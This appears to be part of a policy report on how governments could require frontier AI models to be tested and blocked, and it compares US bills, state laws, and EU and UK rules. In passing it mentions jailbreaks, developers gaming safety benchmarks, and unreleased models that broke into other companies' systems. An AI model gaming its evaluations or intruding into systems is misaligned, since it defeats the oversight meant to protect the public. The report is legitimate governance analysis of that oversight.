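The procedure below is based on the four cases. Officials could adopt it without a new law by writing it into their agreements with developers and publishing it as policy. The time limits are suggestions.

1. Before testing starts, the tester, the developer and the officials who may have to act write down which findings trigger which response. For a jailbreak, the trigger should depend on what it adds to models that people can already use.
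2. One named official makes the government's decision after hearing from the other agencies.
3. That official has five working days from the testers' report. If the deadline passes, the developer may go ahead, unless the official extends it once, in writing.
4. The developer receives written reasons with enough technical detail to reproduce the finding. Staff with clearances can read any secret part.
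5. The developer has two of those days to reply. In an emergency the official may act first, but the restriction ends after seven days unless the official has considered the reply and renews it.
6. Within 90 days, somebody outside the deciding office reviews the case and publishes a judgement on whether the evidence justified the response.

The Brennan Center asked what happens if the 30-day window closes before the government has finished. Under the deadline, the developer may proceed. If the model had to wait, an agency could block it indefinitely by doing nothing. The deadline puts pressure on the agency to decide, but it could also tempt a developer to delay helping the testers. The clock should therefore stop whenever the testers lack working access.

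Written triggers also have weaknesses. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, told Axios that developers could try to game the benchmarks that regulation depends on. A model may also be dangerous in a way that no trigger covers. The emergency power addresses both problems, and it is harder to abuse because it expires quickly.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
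|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger written in advance | None known | No | No shared one | An internal standard, not described in detail |
| Named decider | Company only | Yes, Lutnick | No, several offices took part | Company only |
| Deadline | No | 90 minutes to comply, but no end date for the order | No, only a hope of "coming weeks" | None announced |
| Reasons given to the developer | Own decision | In general terms only | In meetings | Own decision |
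| Right of reply | Not needed | Calls and meetings, but no formal right | Informal talks | Not needed |
| Later review | Partner list revised, no outside review known | Controls lifted, no published review | More testing, no published review | None known |

None of the four cases fully meets the standard. The gaps matter most in the June order, because the government overrode the company's objections. A company that restricts its own model does not need a right of reply, but someone who is not responsible for sales should make the decision, and an outside evaluator should later check the evidence.

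Under this procedure, officials would have passed Amazon's report to both CAISI and Anthropic on the evening of 11 June. CAISI could have spent the next day testing the same prompts on Fable 5 and half a dozen models already on sale. If Anthropic's later results are correct, the older models would have found the same flaws and written the same attack code. In that case, the right response would have been to fix the problem privately and keep Fable 5 available while Anthropic trained its new filter.

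Suspending Fable 5 that night would have been justified if there had been evidence that a Chinese-linked group was using it for attacks that were not possible with other models. The suspension would have ended on 19 June unless Lutnick renewed it. Stopping the trusted partners from using Mythos 5 would have required a separate finding, such as proof that one of them was passing access to a foreign military. In that case, removing only that partner might have been enough.

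## Laws and bills that would make testing binding

The export order of June 2026 forced two models offline, although Congress had never passed a law on testing AI. Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed standing rules to replace such decisions. The proposals differ mainly on who should test, how much officials must prove before they stop a release, and whether a court rules before or after the model becomes unavailable. California, New York and the European Union already have laws on frontier models, but none requires developers to wait for a government test before release.

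### The federal proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models that grew out of that draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic published a policy framework in June and later gave a few congressional offices a draft bill based on it. Politico published the draft bill on 16 October.

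| | Which models | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who may block, and on what proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Energy Department | The department and the developer | No power based on danger, but a developer that refuses testing may not release | No special procedure |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10²⁶, from developers with revenue above $50 million | Licensed private auditors | Developers and enforcement authorities | A court, if an attorney general shows a violation | Higher courts |
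| FRONTIER Act, July version | Over 10²⁶, with outside assessment for the largest developers | Licensed private organisations | The government; the public gets redacted compliance audits | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵, from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | The public gets summaries and the evaluator's review | An agency or a court, after one of four listed violations | Fast court review |
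| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier models | Registered private evaluators, with no licence | Commerce, within 72 hours if the danger is imminent | A federal court, if Commerce shows an imminent risk of mass harm | Higher courts |

The proposals set different size thresholds for the developers they cover. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require continuing outside assessment only of developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. A new company that had spent $12 billion but earned only $1 billion would be exempt, although it would still need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety policy. Anthropic's framework would cover that company, because it applies to developers with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual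 research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts four companies that Anthropic's framework would cover, including Anthropic itself, and possibly Meta as a fifth.

The July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. That seems backwards. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a developer could then build an equally dangerous model without coming under the law.

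OpenAI has been less specific. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Lehane also supported global standards even if they slow the growth of models' abilities. That is a bigger concession than most companies have offered, but it does not specify who could stop a release or on what evidence, and the bills disagree on these points.

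### Private evaluators under a licence

The Risk Evaluation Act takes the simplest approach to who tests by giving the job to the Energy Department. Developers would have to give the department whatever it asks for, including a model's weights, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. The department's laboratories are best suited to testing for nuclear risks, so the bill would need to give them staff to test for other risks.

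Most of the other proposals rely on private evaluators that the developer hires, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have. The Great American AI Act draft would require an outside audit within a year of enactment and another every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The government would license the auditors and could order extra audits after an incident or a large change to a model.

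The FRONTIER Act goes further in giving evaluators a reason to be strict. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This is a clever rule because an evaluator takes a risk by staying silent about a problem. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient evaluator might keep its clients and licence for many years before anything went wrong.

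The bill's definition of adequate protection is more worrying. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $100 million, which the benefits of a popular product could easily outweigh. Whether the public should accept such a gamble is a political question, but the bill would make the answer depend largely on a private evaluator and the company's forecast of how useful its product will be.

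Anthropic's June framework had better ideas on this point than its later bill. Anthropic (2026) suggested that a government agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common fund would pay the evaluators, and they would publish a review of whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, much as METR has done voluntarily.

The draft bill dropped most of this. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But no standards would apply to the evaluators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the least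 bothersome audits at the lowest price.

### The dispute over blocking a model

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
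2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. To continue, the Secretary needs a full written finding, which supports an order lasting 90 days.
3. Each order must state its basis and what would end it. Renewing a final order takes a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The orders could cover a model that only the company's own staff use, which matters because the attack on Hugging Face mainly involved such a model.

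Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. It might not have prevented the June export order, because that order rested on a fear of foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give the same reason. A bill meant to end improvised restrictions should specify how it fits with export controls.

Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by requiring Commerce to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, on a similar threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

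Hashim argues that the bill might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. He does think its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. He attributes the bill's caution to Anthropic's experience of a capricious government. That explanation is fair, and after June Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, but short deadlines and a quick hearing can also protect a developer from government abuse.

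Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He described the draft as a translation of the June framework that did not include everything the company wants. He said the danger threshold came from California law and that the company would narrow the clause on state law. He also said Anthropic wants courts to act quickly on blocking, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

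The workplace comparison supports the critics' case more than Anthropic's. As Mowshowitz points out, American workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order, lasting up to five days, without first notifying the employer. A similar emergency order in Anthropic's bill would have answered much of the criticism. Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that workplace dangers are limited, while some mistakes with frontier AI might be permanent.

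Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in a post on 7 December, which is translated in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Amodei admitted that the company should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill and that the text's limits on state law were too broad. He said Anthropic would support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators working inside companies with the kind of access employees have, waiting periods in AI-driven AI research, and a power to delay or block releases. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

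#### Why "imminent" is a hard standard

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill require an imminent risk, a standard that suits a model somebody is already misusing but is a poor fit for an unreleased one. A tester may show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen without knowing of anybody who plans to try. A judge could reasonably find that such a risk is not imminent.

The right amount of proof also depends on how much the restriction costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week hold costs a developer and its customers $50 million, and that the attack officials fear would do $1 billion of damage. The hold is then worth its cost if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the attack. A court that required harm to be more likely than not would set the threshold at 50%, ten times as high. It would make sense to accept weaker evidence for a short delay before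 release than for withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

### What the November elections changed

None of these bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced and had not moved by September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, which would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a fight over who would run the bill's tests.

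Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses and has to be reintroduced. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is the obvious candidate to chair the committee. In October she published principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

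The proposals have become stricter since the vote. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that were on the table in early December:

| | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | No release without approval |
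| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan has revised it | Private verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, with no binding safety standards |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place is a large change from earlier proposals. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year halt to state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents.

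The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after signing. Models became too capable for UK AISI's practice networks in under eight months, so such a delay could leave regulators writing rules for models no longer in use.

A new law would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, and his June order disclaims mandatory licensing. But Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

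Companies can expect more questions even without a new law. The law firm WilmerHale predicts more congressional oversight and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). That advice is sensible for companies, but it could make voluntary testing agreements harder to get just before binding requirements arrive.

### State, European and British rules

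| | Which models | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who may block, and on what proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | The public gets summaries | No express power | Not applicable |
| Illinois | Similar | The developer, with outside auditors | The public gets the developer's reports | No express power | Not applicable |
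| European Union | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ | The developer; the European Commission may also test | Mainly the Commission, in confidence | The Commission, where it judges this necessary | EU courts |
| United Kingdom | Those that developers offer | UK AISI | Those named in the agreement | Nobody | Not applicable |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety policy and report on each new frontier model, including any role outside evaluators played. Neither law requires outside testing. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for regular independent evaluation and presents this as going beyond both laws.

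Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits but has no system for licensing the auditors. The governor had not signed the bill when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about it in June. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors called SB 315 a statute in July, and Hashim listed it among state laws in October, so it has probably become law, though neither gives a signing date. The state's own records would confirm its status.

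California has since started to build its own audit system. LaCasse reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 sets a date of January 2028, and AB 1405 sets one of January 2029. Neither law includes a power to shut down a model. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* that Anthropic has supported a Massachusetts safety bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposes. OpenAI prefers a requirement like the one in Illinois.

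The European Union has the strongest power to require testing now in force. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by red-teaming. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether the model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can later restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

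The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but it does not seem to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 in the first four months. This is only weak evidence of reluctance, because the Commission would normally ask for documents first and can do so confidentially. The threat of an evaluation may also make companies answer its questions more fully. But the power applies only to models on the European market, so a developer can avoid it for a while by launching elsewhere first. People there would then be using a model that no European official had examined.

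Britain has no comparable law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but UK AISI still tests under voluntary agreements. The 17 days it lost in autumn 2026 are the best argument for a legal right to test. With such a law, Britain could fine a company that sold an untested model there, but it could not easily make an American company hand over a model that the US government wanted to keep in the United States.

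### Prior approval or later intervention

The MONITOR Act uses prior approval, which keeps a model off the market until officials accept it. The July FRONTIER Act uses disclosure with a power to intervene, so a model goes on sale unless officials act. If officials are in doubt, release is therefore delayed under the MONITOR Act but goes ahead under the FRONTIER Act.

A country that adopts licensing for AI will also need emergency powers to act after approval, as aircraft certification shows. No airline may fly passengers in a new type of airliner until regulators have certified its design. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and the agency grounded the type in March 2019, after most other countries had done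 so. Certification gave little protection when the maker had largely checked itself, and regulators still needed the power to ground the plane afterwards.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. Aviation regulators have decades of agreed standards, while AI testers still disagree about how to show that a model is below a threshold. Developers can change an AI model's safeguards at any time, whereas any change to a certified aircraft design needs the regulator's approval. AI models, unlike most planes, also face intelligent attackers looking for weaknesses that inspectors missed. Finally, a prototype aircraft mainly endangers its crew, but unreleased models have already broken into other companies' systems, and a licence that applies only at release would not address that risk.

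Limited testing capacity is a more immediate obstacle. Suppose eight developers each released five models a year that needed approval. The American testing center's $10 million budget would allow $250,000 for each of the 40 models, less than half the cost of the single set of hacking tests priced at $600,000 earlier. Officials would have to delay most releases or approve them on weak evidence. Approval based on weak evidence might be worse than no approval, because customers would trust it.

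Later intervention takes fewer resources, since officials can concentrate on the few models that look dangerous. But it works only if they learn of the danger in time to act. A system that relies on it therefore needs compulsory testing before release and a timely report to the government.

For closed models, the best design would probably require notice and testing, followed by a short waiting period. The developer could then release the model unless a named official had issued a hold, with written reasons and a quick hearing. A two-week hold should require only reasonable suspicion, while a longer hold or a withdrawal should require a full finding and then court review. This design would use most of the FRONTIER Act's mechanisms without its imminence requirement.

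Unlike other models, open-weight models cannot be recalled after release, so the case for requiring prior approval is strong for them, at least above a published danger threshold. However, American developers would obey the rule and most foreign ones would not. A government that adopted it should therefore set the threshold relative to the best open model already available, and put at least as much effort into helping hospitals and power companies prepare for the models it cannot stop.
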